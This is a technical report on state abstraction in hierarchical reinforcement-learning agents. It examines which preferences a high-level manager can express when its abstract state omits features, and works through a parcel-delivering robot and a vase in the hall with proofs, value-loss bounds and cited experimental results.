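# State abstraction in hierarchical agents and the preferences a high-level planner can express

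## Two-level agents, state abstraction and a running example

A hierarchical agent is a program that makes decisions at more than one level of detail. Its upper level plans in large steps, such as taking a parcel to the next room, and its lower levels turn each large step into small ones, such as rolling forward or closing a gripper. The upper level also usually plans over a simplified description of the world, called a state abstraction, because a full description is often too large to search. State abstraction discards information by design, and most research on it concerns how much reward the agent loses as a result. A related question is which preferences about a feature of the world the upper level can still hold, or act on, when its description omits that feature. The answer bears on whether the agent breaks things on the way to its goal, and on which human wishes it can take into account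 when planning.

Here, an agent prefers one outcome to another if the reward it maximises is higher for the first, or if it chooses the first over the second. The word "preference" implies nothing about whether the agent has feelings.

### Markov decision processes

The standard model comes from reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by acting and receiving numerical rewards. It is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, writes as six items:

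- a set of states $S$, each a complete configuration of the world;
- a set of actions $A$;
- a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$;
- a reward function $R$, which returns a number for each transition;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, which makes a reward count for less the later it arrives;
- a probability of starting in each state.

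A state description is "Markov" if the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. If a description lacks this property, a modeller can often fix this by adding the last few observations to the state.

A policy $\pi$ gives, for each state, the probability of taking each action. Its value at a state is the discounted reward that the agent can expect when it starts there and follows the policy:

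$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots \mid s_0 = s,\ \pi \,\right]$$

An optimal policy has the highest possible value at every state. The designer can specify what they want from the agent only through $R$. Abel adopts as a working assumption what Richard Sutton named the reward hypothesis, that all goals and purposes amount to maximising an expected sum of rewards, but adds that it deserves more philosophical scrutiny than it has had. Even if the hypothesis is true, $R$ takes states as its input, so it can penalise a broken window only if some part of the state, or of the transition between states, differs when the window breaks.

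### Options, managers and workers

In a standard MDP, every action lasts one time step. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, added longer courses of action, which they called options. An option consists of an initiation set, which lists the states where it may start; a policy, which picks the actions while it runs; and a termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state. In their example of opening a door, the option may start wherever a door is present, its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it stops when the door is open. An ordinary action counts as an option that lasts one step.

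To plan with an option, an agent needs to know what it earns and where it ends. If the option $o$ starts in $s$ and runs for a random number of steps $k$, the two quantities are

$$r(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \cdots + \gamma^{k-1} r_k \,\right], \qquad p(s' \mid s,o) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^k \Pr(o \text{ stops in } s' \text{ after } k \text{ steps}).$$

The second formula includes the discount, so a slow option's destination gets less weight than a fast one's. Sutton and his co-authors proved that any MDP with a fixed set of options forms a semi-Markov decision process, in which each choice may last a different length of time. The familiar planning and learning methods apply to it almost unchanged. The planner can treat each option as a single action with a known reward and a known distribution of end states.

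The agent therefore has two levels. The upper level, the manager, chooses among options, and the lower level, the worker, turns each choice into primitive actions. Feudal reinforcement learning, an early scheme in which each level sets tasks for the one below, made the term "manager" familiar. The manager reads the state, picks an option and waits while the worker acts. When the option stops, the manager reads the state again. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) call this arrangement call-and-return in their survey of the field, *Discovering Temporal Structure*. Other designs let the manager interrupt an option that no longer looks worthwhile.

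The semi-Markov theorem keeps every state of the original problem, so a manager that follows it exactly observes everything the worker observes. But Sutton and colleagues also allow options to use a more detailed state than the policy that selects them, and they cite MAXQ, a framework that breaks a task into a tree of subtasks, as an example. This report concerns the preferences of managers that have a coarser view of the state than their workers.

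### State abstraction

A state abstraction is a function $\phi$ that maps each ground state, meaning each state of the full problem, to an abstract state. Usually several ground states map to the same abstract state, and together they form a block. Abel illustrates the idea with an agent that walks down a wide, empty hallway towards an exit at the far end. The ground state has two coordinates, but the sideways one doesn't affect which step is best, so $\phi$ can drop it. This reduces a grid of $N \times M$ cells to $M$ abstract states, one for each distance along the hall.

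A manager that works through $\phi$ has a policy over abstract states. Run in the real world, that policy first computes $\phi(s)$ and then chooses, so it gives the same choice probabilities everywhere within a block. The manager may also need a reward and a transition function of its own. Abel builds them by averaging over the block with weights $w(s)$ that sum to 1 within it. He does this for single actions; with options in their place, and with $x$ standing for an abstract state and for its block, the reward becomes

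$$R_\phi(x, o) = \sum_{s \in x} w(s)\, r(s, o).$$

This is one way to obtain an abstract reward, which is any reward that depends only on abstract states and options. A ground reward depends on the ground state and the primitive action. The choice of weights matters because the average changes if the agent visits some members of the block more often than others.

Averaging can also spoil the Markov property. Suppose that $\phi$ merges all the cells of a region and the agent steps forward from one of them. Whether it leaves the region depends on which cell it was in, and the abstract state no longer contains that information. This is called aliasing. The agent treats different ground states as one, so the abstract state stops predicting what follows. Abel concedes that no Markov model over the merged states will then match every real trajectory, but argues that a wrong model can still be useful.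 Sutton and colleagues contrast this with options: a plan made from correct option models over full states achieves the value that the planner computed for it, whereas a plan made over merged states generally has no such guarantee, even if its models are correct. Stricter criteria for merging exist largely to fix this. Bisimulation, for example, requires merged states to have equal rewards and equal chances of reaching each block.

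These definitions suggest that the manager cannot tell apart ground states that $\phi$ merges. By definition, if the manager reaches two ground states in one block with the same record of past abstract states and options, its input is identical in both cases. Its policy is therefore the same, and so is any abstract reward. This suggests, less securely, that the manager can care only about what its abstract state keeps. The inference is less secure because someone may give the manager a reward computed from the ground state, and because a worker with the full view may act on details that the manager lacks.

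Abel makes a similar point about a hiker in the woods, writing that a state abstraction determines which changes to the environment "count as substantive". If the hiker's map has six places on it, crossing the bridge counts as a change but a shift in the clouds does not. Ignoring the clouds is harmless as long as the weather doesn't affect the walk.

When the state leaves out a feature that matters to the task, the planner can miss useful actions. Ciosek and Silver (2015), in *Value Iteration with Options and State Aggregation*, used a standard test problem in which a taxi on a grid collects a passenger, drives to a destination and has to watch its fuel. They removed the fuel level from the state, which cut about 7,000 states to 501, and planned with the smaller set. The resulting policy carried passengers correctly whenever the tank held enough fuel, but it never visited the pump, because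 the planner had no state in which the tank was low and a detour was worth making. Ciosek and Silver present this as an advantage of the method, since it gives a quick approximate solution to a designer who feels able to ignore some aspect of the system. The quality of the approximation depends on whether the designer is right to ignore it.

### The parcel and the vase

Consider a robot that carries parcels from room A to room B. Its ground state is a triple $(p, k, v)$: the cell $p$ that the robot occupies, the whereabouts $k$ of the parcel (in A, on the robot, or in B), and the condition $v$ of a vase that stands in the hall between the rooms, which is either intact or broken. The manager's state holds only room and parcel:

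$$\phi(p, k, v) = (\text{room}(p),\ k).$$

Every block therefore mixes states in which the vase is whole with states in which it lies in pieces.

Once the parcel is on board, the manager can choose between two options. The hall takes 4 steps and crosses the vase's spot, which breaks the vase if it is still intact. The side passage takes 6 steps and stays well away from the vase. The ground reward is $-1$ for each step, with a further $-10$ when the vase breaks. Rewards are undiscounted ($\gamma = 1$), and a broken vase stays broken from one parcel to the next. The worker observes the whole ground state. The manager observes its own state only when an option has ended, so the room that $\phi$ assigns to the cells in between doesn't matter. Both options take the manager's state from "room A, parcel on the robot" to "room B, parcel on the robot".

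The vase example appears in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), where a robot has to move a box across a room and a vase of water stands in its path. A robot rewarded only for moving the box will probably knock the vase over. The broken vase is a side effect, a change to the world that the task does not need and that people may mind. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) discusses the same case and says that such an objective may implicitly express indifference to the vase. It also contains a small grid puzzle with a similar choice of routes, in which the agent earns reward for reaching a goal and a box blocks the way. The designers want the agent to take the longer path, which pushes the box to a place from which the agent could still move it back.

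Both works attribute the problem to a reward that has no term for the thing that breaks. The parcel robot's ground reward does penalize breaking the vase, and much more heavily than taking a few extra steps, but the manager's state leaves out the vase.

### Why designers abstract the upper level

Dropping a variable can hide a vase or an empty tank from the manager, but the main obstacle to letting it see everything is the size of the search. Each extra yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states, and a household contains a great many such facts. Ciosek and Silver measured how much merging states helps on the taxi problem with fuel included. They used value iteration, a planning method that starts with a guess at every state's value and repeatedly corrects it by looking one choice ahead. The merged version kept only the taxi's position, which reduced 7,001 states to 26. They ran every combination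 of merging and options, each time until they had the exact solution to the full problem.

| States and choices | Rounds of value iteration | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Full states, single actions | 22 | 11.64 s |
| Full states, options added | 14 | 78.20 s |
| Merged states, single actions | 330 merged, then 19 full | 11.73 s |
| Merged states, options added | 17 merged, then 7 full | 6.55 s |

Options alone cut the number of rounds but made each one so much slower that the total time rose almost sevenfold. Merging alone gave no improvement. The two together nearly halved the time, and in a version of the problem with random failures to move, the speed-up was about sevenfold. These figures slightly overstate the method's benefit, because the baseline is a form of value iteration that builds complete models as it goes. Plain value iteration solved the same taxi problem in 6.43 seconds, against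 4.57 for the best version with options and merging. Unlike the parcel robot, Ciosek and Silver's program used the merged states to work out its options and then returned to the full state, which is why it still found the optimal values. A manager that never returns to the full state is not guaranteed to find them.

Options also shorten the horizon, the number of decisions between now and the goal. Sutton and colleagues tested this on a grid of four rooms joined by doorways, with options that take the agent from anywhere in a room to one of its exits. When the planner used only single steps, accurate values spread outwards from the goal by one cell per round, and most of the grid still had none after two rounds. With the doorway options, every cell had an accurate value by then. Sutton and colleagues note that this case was favourable because the goal was a doorway. When they put the goal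 in the middle of a room, the doorway options alone could never reach it, and the planner needed single steps as well. Klissarov and colleagues say that, in general, options reduce hundreds of primitive steps to a handful of decisions. They add that a planner accumulates less of its model's error when it applies the model fewer times over the same stretch.

The last advantage of a hierarchy is that skills can be reused. A robot that has learned to open doors can use that skill in every errand that involves a door, without relearning the motor control. But the stored skill may fail on a door that sticks and needs an unusual push, where a more flexible low-level policy would have succeeded, and a fixed set of options can exclude the best behaviour. Finding a good set of skills can also take more data and computation than solving a single task directly, so a hierarchy tends to be worthwhile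 when the agent has many tasks to do or already has skills from earlier work.

Klissarov and colleagues attribute reuse to modularity, meaning that an agent can reuse the solution to a subtask without concern for exactly how it was solved. For a parcel that has to reach room B, "how" includes the choice between the hall and the side passage, and therefore what happens to the vase.

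## Which preferences can be written over an abstract state

When the parcel robot finishes a delivery, its manager has a short log of where the robot started, which option the manager chose and where the robot ended up. The manager can compute a preference on its own exactly when that preference is a function of this log.

### The condition

Write a ground history as the full sequence of ground states and primitive actions in a run, $h = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T)$, with a note of which option was running at each step. If the manager chose options $o_0, \dots, o_{n-1}$ at times $t_0, \dots, t_{n-1}$, and the last one stopped at $t_n$, then its record is

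$$\rho(h) = (\phi(s_{t_0}),\, o_0,\, \phi(s_{t_1}),\, o_1,\, \dots,\, o_{n-1},\, \phi(s_{t_n})).$$

Let $u$ assign a number to every ground history, with higher numbers for better histories. A discounted sum of ground rewards is one such $u$, but $u$ doesn't have to be a sum. The preference is expressible if some function $f$ of the record reproduces it, so that $u(h) = f(\rho(h))$ for every $h$. Such an $f$ exists exactly when

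$$\rho(h) = \rho(h') \;\Rightarrow\; u(h) = u(h') \qquad \text{for all } h, h'.$$

To prove this, first suppose that $f$ exists and that $h$ and $h'$ have the same record. Then $u(h) = f(\rho(h)) = f(\rho(h')) = u(h')$, so the condition holds. Conversely, suppose the condition holds. For each record $m$ that some history produces, pick any such history $h$ and set $f(m) = u(h)$. By the condition, every choice of $h$ gives the same value, so $f$ is well defined and $f(\rho(h)) = u(h)$ for every history $h$.

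The parcel robot's ground reward fails this test. In one run, the robot makes a single delivery through the hall with the vase whole at the start, and earns $-4$ for its steps and $-10$ for breaking the vase. In a second run, it makes the same delivery with the vase already broken, and earns only $-4$. Both runs leave the same record: room A with the parcel on board, the hall option, then room B with the parcel on board. Any function of the record gives both runs the same value, so it cannot reproduce the 10-point difference.

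The record does contain the option, however, so the manager can express a general dislike of the hall by preferring the side passage on every trip. It can't use this record to prefer the side passage only while there is a vase to protect.

The same restriction applies to the manager's choices. Abel defines value loss as the gap, measured by the ground reward, between the optimal policy and the best policy that depends only on abstract states. A small gap doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn good behaviour, but a large gap rules it out, since an agent cannot learn a policy it cannot represent. For a single delivery, the optimal policy takes the side passage if the vase is whole (for $-6$) and the hall if it is broken (for $-4$), but no policy over the manager's abstract states does both.

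When $u$ fails the condition, the closest expressible substitute in mean squared error is the average of $u$ over all the histories that share a record. Computing that average requires knowing how common each of those histories is, which causes trouble later.

### Counting what the abstraction removes

A world with 10 yes-or-no features has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ground states. The designer can choose the reward for each state freely, so the possible rewards form a space of 1,024 dimensions. If $\phi$ keeps 4 of the features and drops 6, it groups the ground states into $2^4 = 16$ blocks of 64. A reward on abstract states has one free number per block, so these rewards form a 16-dimensional subspace of the original space.

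The other 1,008 dimensions contain the rewards that average to zero within every block. Each block of 64 states has 63 independent ways to assign such values, so the 16 blocks together give $16 \times 63 = 1{,}008$. In general, dropping $k$ binary features leaves a fraction $2^{-k}$ of the dimensions. Letting the reward also depend on the option multiplies both counts by the number of options, so the fraction stays the same. The number of policies shrinks even faster. With two options available in every state, there are $2^{1024}$ deterministic policies over the ground states and $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ over the abstract ones.

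The count includes every preference the designer could have written, so it probably exaggerates the loss for most realistic wishes. Most of the 1,024 dimensions belong to preferences that nobody has, such as minding a broken vase only when the lights are off and the number of open doors is odd. Someone whose preferences add up over the features needs 11 numbers, a baseline and one weight per feature, of which 5 survive. If nobody cares about the 6 features that $\phi$ drops, nothing of value is lost. But losing a single dimension is enough to do harm if it is the weight on the vase.

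### The average and the residual

A ground reward that fails the condition still has a part that the manager can use. For each option, subtract the block average $R_\phi$ from the ground reward:

$$r(s,o) = R_\phi(\phi(s), o) + \delta(s,o), \qquad \sum_{s \in x} w(s)\,\delta(s,o) = 0 \ \text{ for every block } x.$$

The residual $\delta$ is the part of the reward that varies within a block, so no function of the abstract state and option can represent it.

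For the parcel robot, let $q$ be the weight on a whole vase within the block where the robot starts its trip. The average reward of the hall is $-4 - 10q$, and the residual is $-10(1-q)$ if the vase is whole and $+10q$ if it is broken. The side passage earns $-6$ either way, so its residual is zero. A manager that plans one delivery with these averages picks the hall when $q$ is below 0.2 and the side passage when it is above 0.2, whether the vase is actually whole or broken.

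Even with correct averages, the manager can therefore earn less than an agent that observes the vase, because it has to make one decision for the whole block. At $q = 0.5$, the informed agent could earn $-5$ on average by taking the side passage half the time and the hall the other half, while the manager's best single choice earns $-6$. The gap is largest at $q = 0.2$, where the informed agent averages $-4.4$ and the manager still earns $-6$.

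Guan, Maity and Tsiotras (2026), in *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning*, isolate this cost in a general theorem. They bound the error in the values that an agent computes over merged states by

$$\frac{2\epsilon_\Gamma + \delta_\Gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\epsilon_\Gamma$ is half the largest spread of true optimal values within any block. It arises from using one number for states with different values. The other term, $\delta_\Gamma$, is the value lost by using one choice for all the states in a block. It arises because the average value of each state's best action is higher than the best average value of any single action. In the paper's grid-world example, a coarse block near one corner contains cells that require different moves. The agent has to randomise there and may stall, and splitting the block removes the problem.

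They also point out that the value lost through a shared choice depends on the actions, so it can't be detected from state values alone. Their algorithm compares the estimated value of each action in a block with the corresponding estimates for the block's parts, and splits the block where these differ. This works for features that change the rewards the agent receives, but gives no reason to split a block over any other feature.

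### Why the average depends on the workers

The workers affect the average $R_\phi(x,o)$ through both the option rewards $r(s,o)$ and the weights $w(s)$. The rewards depend on what the workers do while an option runs. Guan and colleagues weight each state in a block by how often the agent visits it under its own policy, which depends on the condition the workers leave the world in.

A designer could fix the weights in advance, such as by weighting all the states in a block equally. This makes the average stable, but it may then reflect states the agent rarely visits. *Approximation Benefits of Policy Gradient Methods with Aggregated States* (2020) contains a decision problem built to show this danger. With equal weights, approximate policy iteration, a standard method that alternates between estimating values and improving the policy, can do worse than the guarantee proved for policy gradient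 methods, which adjust the policy directly. The gap can be a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 20 when $\gamma = 0.95$.

Retraining a worker can make a manager's correct average wrong. Suppose the hall worker originally steered around the vase, which took 5 steps instead of 4. The vase never broke, so the manager learned an average of $-5$ for the hall and rightly preferred it to the side passage at $-6$. Engineers then retrain the worker to move faster, and it starts going straight through the vase. The next trip earns $-14$, but the manager keeps choosing the hall because its stored average is still $-5$. The manager's record of the trip is the same as before. If it also logs how long each option takes, the only change it can detect is that the hall takes one step fewer, which looks like an improvement.

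Researchers in hierarchical learning mostly treat this as an obstacle to training. As Klissarov and colleagues explain, the parts of a hierarchical agent are defined in terms of one another, so a change in one changes the learning problem for the others. A common response is to learn the options in a separate phase while the manager explores, for example by choosing among them at random. This keeps the manager's preferences out of the early data, but any weights estimated in this phase reflect random choices and can become wrong once the manager starts to choose according to its preferences.

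Another response is to stop training the workers. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) uses a lower level with no learnable parts and proves that the upper level's transition probabilities and rewards then stay constant. The proof covers transitions and rewards from a given state $s$. If $\phi$ merges states, a frozen worker keeps $r(s,o)$ constant, but the mix of states within the block can still change. For example, once the parcel robot has broken the vase, every later trip starts with $q = 0$, even without retraining. A designer who wants the average to stay accurate therefore has to monitor the mix as well as the workers.

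### A bound on the loss

The value loss is small if the residual is small everywhere and the merged states differ only in their rewards. More precisely, assume that for each option, all the ground states in a block have the same discounted probability of ending in each block, and that $|\delta(s,o)| \le \varepsilon$ for every state and option. The parcel robot satisfies the first assumption because both routes end in room B whatever the condition of the vase.

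We compare the original decision problem, with values $V$, to a copy with values $\bar V$ in which each ground reward $r(s,o)$ is replaced by its block average. Deriving the bound takes three steps.

1. Any policy has nearly the same value in both problems. At each decision the rewards differ by at most $\varepsilon$, and the decision numbered $t$, counting from zero, carries a discount of at most $\gamma^t$. The total difference is at most $\varepsilon + \gamma\varepsilon + \gamma^2\varepsilon + \cdots = \varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.
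2. In the copy, merged states have equal rewards and equal chances of reaching each block. Nothing within a block affects which option is best, so some optimal policy $\pi_\phi$ depends only on the abstract state.
3. Moving from the original problem to the copy costs at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and so does moving back:

$$V^*(s) \;\le\; \bar V^{\pi_\phi}(s) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; V^{\pi_\phi}(s) + \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

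With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a manager that plans with the averages loses at most $2 \times 0.1 / 0.05 = 4$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible total is $1/0.05 = 20$, so the loss is at most a fifth of that total.

The bound grows quickly when the merged states also differ in where their options lead. *Achieving Sample and Computational Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Action Space Reduction* (2023) derives a bound of the same form for merging actions instead of states. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the coefficient on reward errors, $2/(1-\gamma)$, is 40, and the coefficient on transition errors, $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, is 760. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) gives a bound of $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ for a different criterion, which merges states whose optimal action values lie within $\varepsilon$ of each other. For the numbers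 above, this bound is 80, which provides no guarantee because it is four times the highest possible total.

The simpler bound can also fail to rule anything out. At $q = 0.5$, the hall's residual is 5 in either direction. If the robot faced the choice of route at every decision, with $\gamma = 0.95$, the bound would allow a loss of 200, which is the largest difference that rewards between $-14$ and $-4$ could produce over the whole run. The bound is still useful when the penalty for the vase is small, but not when it outweighs the rest of the errand.

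A small $\varepsilon$ also doesn't guarantee that the abstraction preserves preferences the designer left out of the ground reward. If the reward has no term for the vase, merging states that differ only in whether the vase is broken leaves a residual of zero, and the bound correctly implies that the manager loses no reward when the vase breaks.

### When the record adds distinctions

Although the manager's record leaves out some information, it can also contain information that the *current* ground state lacks. Two runs may reach the same ground state after different options. If they then take the same action, a reward that depends only on the current state and action must be the same for both, but a reward that depends on the record can differ.

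Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, build a method on this fact. They start from wishes about how an agent should do its task, such as the order in which it takes the parts, and compare two ways of writing them down. A flat reward $r(s,a)$ depends on the ground state and the primitive action. Their hierarchical alternative has two functions:

- a high-level reward $r_H(o^-, s, o)$, which depends on the previous option $o^-$, the state and the option that the manager now picks;
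- a low-level reward $r_L(s, o, a)$, which depends on the state, the option under way and the worker's action.

They prove that each function can express something that a flat reward cannot. For the high-level reward, take two sequences of subtasks, $o_1$ then $o_2$, and $o_1'$ then $o_2'$, where both $o_1$ and $o_1'$ end in the same state $s^*$. The designer wants the agent to finish whichever sequence it began. A flat reward at $s^*$ doesn't depend on how the agent got there, so it can't favour $o_2$ after $o_1$ and $o_2'$ after $o_1'$, but $r_H$ can because it takes $o^-$ as an input. The low-level argument is similar. If the right way to act depends on the option under way, a flat reward can't express this because it gives the same number for every option.

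These proofs use the full ground state, so Qian and colleagues study what a record of options adds separately from what a state abstraction removes.

The method was tested in three simulated worlds. In Rescue World, a robot collects and delivers food and medical supplies, a task of 8 subtasks that each take up to about 10 steps. The high-level preference is to deliver everything of one type before switching to the other, and the low-level preference is to avoid danger zones while carrying supplies. In iTHOR, a simulated household, the agent moves apples and eggs from a table to a sink. The high-level preference is to alternate between apples and eggs, and the low-level preference is to keep away from a stool when fetching or delivering an egg. In Kitchen, the agent makes a salad and should chop the ingredients in a set order, such as tomatoes, then onions, then lettuce. The low-level workers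 in Kitchen are fixed, so there was no low-level reward to design.

The language model GPT-4o wrote the rewards as code from descriptions of the task and the wishes. Qian and colleagues generated 24 candidates for each kind of reward in each world, discarded those that didn't run, and trained hierarchical agents on the rest. They scored the results with their own handwritten measure of each wish. The table gives the share of policies that reached the highest possible score on the high-level wish. For the two designed rewards, it counts only candidates whose agents completed the task. The last column covers 5 training runs with the task reward alone.

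| World | High-level wish | Hierarchical reward | Flat reward | Task reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World | Finish one type of supply before the other | 76.92% | 12.50% | 20.00% |
| iTHOR | Alternate between apples and eggs | 87.50% | 0% | 0% |
| Kitchen | Chop in the preferred order | 92.86% | 10.00% | 0% |

The samples are small. With at most 24 candidates, 76.92% must be 10 of 13 policies, and 92.86% must be 13 of 14. But the gaps are wide and run in the same direction in all three worlds. Qian and colleagues attribute the occasional success of flat rewards in Rescue World to coincidence, and one in five of the agents trained on the task reward alone also happened to deliver in the preferred order. Excluding agents that failed the task probably makes the flat rewards look better than they are, since these rewards were less likely to preserve an agent's ability to finish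 it.

Qian and colleagues also had 30 participants, 15 for Rescue World and 15 for Kitchen, give usable ratings of the agents from videos, without knowing which method had produced them. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the hierarchical agents 4.76 for delivering one type at a time and the flat agents 2.42. For the chopping order, the ratings were 4.47 and 1.70. The two methods received similar ratings for avoiding danger zones, which fits the theory because the state already shows whether the robot is carrying something. The videos showed only agents that completed the task, so the ratings don't reflect how often each method fails to complete it.

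### Memory or hierarchy

The proofs show that a hierarchy lets a designer express preferences that a flat agent can't express without extra information in its state. The high-level proof depends on $o^-$, a memory of the previous option. A flat agent whose state includes the same memory could have a reward that depends on it too. In Rescue World, one extra bit for the type of the last delivery would be enough to tell whether the robot is about to switch. The flat rewards in the experiment had no such bit, and the instructions to the language model forbade code that stores information between calls. Similarly, for the low-level proof, a flat agent could carry a label for the subtask it is pursuing.

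A reward machine is a small finite-state device that changes its internal state when specified events occur, such as the agent picking up an item. Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2023) explain in *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* that the internal state should summarise the relevant past, so that a reward that depends on history becomes Markov when the agent tracks the machine's state together with the world's. They let one machine call another, as a program calls a subroutine, and prove that every such hierarchy has a flat equivalent that behaves identically but can be exponentially larger. In their experiments, agents learned faster with a handwritten hierarchy than with its flat equivalent, and in some cases it was feasible to learn the hierarchy from experience but not the flat machine.

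On this evidence, memory lets a designer express more preferences, and hierarchy makes preferences easier to write down and learn. Qian and colleagues' control experiment, which replaced the language model's rewards with handwritten ones, supports this. In Rescue World and iTHOR, every agent with a handwritten hierarchical reward satisfied the high-level preference perfectly, and no agent with a handwritten flat reward did. In Kitchen, agents with either kind of reward succeeded every time. The Kitchen state shows which ingredients are already chopped, so the last subtask can be inferred from the state alone, even with a flat reward.

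The Kitchen gap of 92.86% against 10% therefore reflects how much easier the hierarchical version was to write. For the flat version, GPT-4o had to work out from coordinates which ingredient the agent was chopping, and only one candidate got it right. For the hierarchical version, it could refer to an option called "chop onion". A stronger model might well close this gap, but it couldn't close the gaps in Rescue World and iTHOR without access to the missing memory.

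The handwritten flat reward in iTHOR also lacks a distinction it needs. The agent was meant to avoid the stool on trips with eggs. The flat reward achieved a perfect score on this, but its agents avoided the stool on every trip, just as a manager might avoid the hall whether or not the vase is whole.

Memory can also make the parcel robot's preference expressible. Suppose that every run starts with a whole vase and that only the robot, on its way through the hall, can break it. Then the vase is broken exactly when the hall option appears earlier in the record. Any two histories with the same record therefore leave the vase in the same condition, so the ground reward passes the test that it failed before, although $\phi$ is unchanged. The manager needs one bit of memory to record whether it has used the hall.

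A manager can therefore express preferences about anything its whole record determines, which may include more than its abstract state keeps. Options in the record can stand in for a feature that $\phi$ has dropped, but only as long as they determine that feature. If a cat can also knock over the vase, two runs with the same record may differ in whether the vase was knocked over, and the manager can no longer express the preference.

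### Limits that remain with the full state

Even a manager that observed every detail of the world could not act on every preference through an ordinary reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a designer can convey with a reward that depends only on states and actions, not on history. They considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). For each kind, they proved that some tasks cannot be conveyed by such a reward, even in a finite world that the designer knows completely.

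In one of their examples, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction it picks. The four acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. If a reward makes all four optimal, then each direction is an optimal choice in every cell that these policies share. A policy that goes left in one cell and up in the next is then also optimal, although the designer wanted to exclude it. The smallest example has two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one state. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes it optimal to use the same action in both states.

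Some counterexamples matter less than others. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses one in which two policies differ only in a state that neither ever reaches. No reward can rank one above the other, but the two policies behave identically, so it is hard to see what a designer would lose. In the same-direction task, by contrast, the unwanted policies behave differently from the wanted ones.

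Such cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time, mostly in worlds with four states and three actions, and in nearly all settings some sets had no suitable reward. The share with a reward fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. They also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward, or reports that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. If the merged states behave alike, a designer could run the same check on a manager's abstract states and learn before training whether a reward can express a given task. Abel and colleagues assume that the designer and the agent use the same states, and they leave to future work the case in which the designer doesn't know how the agent represents the world.

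The two limits have different remedies. In the same-direction task, the state is missing the agent's previous move, so the designer can add it and reward the agent for repeating it. Another remedy is to use several rewards and keep them separate instead of adding them up. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that every set of deterministic policies can be characterised by some collection of such rewards. It also gives conditions under which these rewards can realise a given set of acceptable policies, but no algorithm for checking those conditions. Neither remedy necessarily helps with a vase that the cat may have broken. The manager can't tell from its previous moves what the cat did, and if each of the separate rewards depends only on abstract states and options, each has the same value whether or not the vase is whole.

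## What reaches the manager through rewards and options

The test for an expressible preference covers what the manager can compute from its own record, but a manager doesn't have to compute its own reward. If the environment computes the reward from the ground state and passes on the total, that total includes the penalty for the broken vase. The manager can then learn to avoid the hall even though nothing in its state refers to a vase. This is the most serious objection to the claim that a manager can have preferences only about what its abstract state keeps, and it is partly right.

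How far the claim holds depends on three channels between the world and the manager. The first is observation, the abstract state the manager reads when it chooses. The second is reward, the total it receives for an option, which may depend on ground states or only on abstract ones. The third is the set of options, because a cost can change the manager's choice only if two available options differ in that cost. Small changes to the parcel robot's situation open or close these channels one at a time.

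### The vase in the ground reward

Suppose a caretaker puts a new vase in the hall before every trip, and the manager receives the ground reward. The hall earns $-4 - 10 = -14$ and the side passage earns $-6$. Once the manager has tried both routes, it always takes the side passage. Its state still holds only room and parcel, yet it behaves exactly like a manager that observes the vase.

The two managers part ways when the vase is there only sometimes. Let the caretaker put out a vase before one trip in ten, chosen at random, and clear the hall before the others. The hall now averages

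$$0.9 \times (-4) + 0.1 \times (-14) = -5,$$

which beats $-6$, so the manager takes the hall on every trip and breaks every vase the caretaker puts there. A manager that observed the vase would use the side passage on one trip in ten and average $0.9 \times (-4) + 0.1 \times (-6) = -4.2$. Over 100 trips, the uninformed manager loses about 80 points by comparison and breaks about ten vases.

Above the 20% at which it switches routes, the manager errs in the other direction. At 30%, it always takes the side passage and earns $-6$, even though the detour is unnecessary seven times in ten. An informed manager would average $-4.6$.

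A larger penalty moves the switching point. If the penalty for breaking the vase is $c$ and the vase is present on a fraction $q$ of trips, the hall averages $-4 - cq$, and the manager stops choosing it once $q$ exceeds $2/c$. With $c = 100$, that threshold is 2%. The designer can make the manager as cautious as they like, but the extra caution also applies when the hall is empty.

The average can also depend on which route the manager usually takes. Suppose instead that the caretaker never removes a whole vase, and replaces a broken one with a probability of 10% before each trip. A manager that always uses the hall finds a whole vase on one trip in ten, so the hall averages $-5$, which is better than the side passage. If the manager usually takes the side passage, a new vase eventually arrives and stays whole until the manager tries the hall. That trial earns $-14$, which is worse than the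 side passage. Each habit produces data that supports it, so two identical managers could settle on opposite routes because of luck in their first few trips.

The reward can do more than this if the design stores the last reward in the manager's state, where it serves as an observation. A manager that has just received $-14$ for the hall can infer that a vase there has broken. If nobody replaces broken vases, it can use the hall freely from then on, so it has a conditional preference after all. This doesn't help when the caretaker decides at random before each trip, because the last reward then contains no information about the next one.

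### Rewards computed from abstract states

Now suppose the manager receives only an abstract reward, in which the designer has entered the step counts as fixed penalties of 4 for the hall and 6 for the side passage. The manager takes the hall on every trip, even if there is always a vase in it. Experience can't change this, because the reward includes no penalty for breaking the vase.

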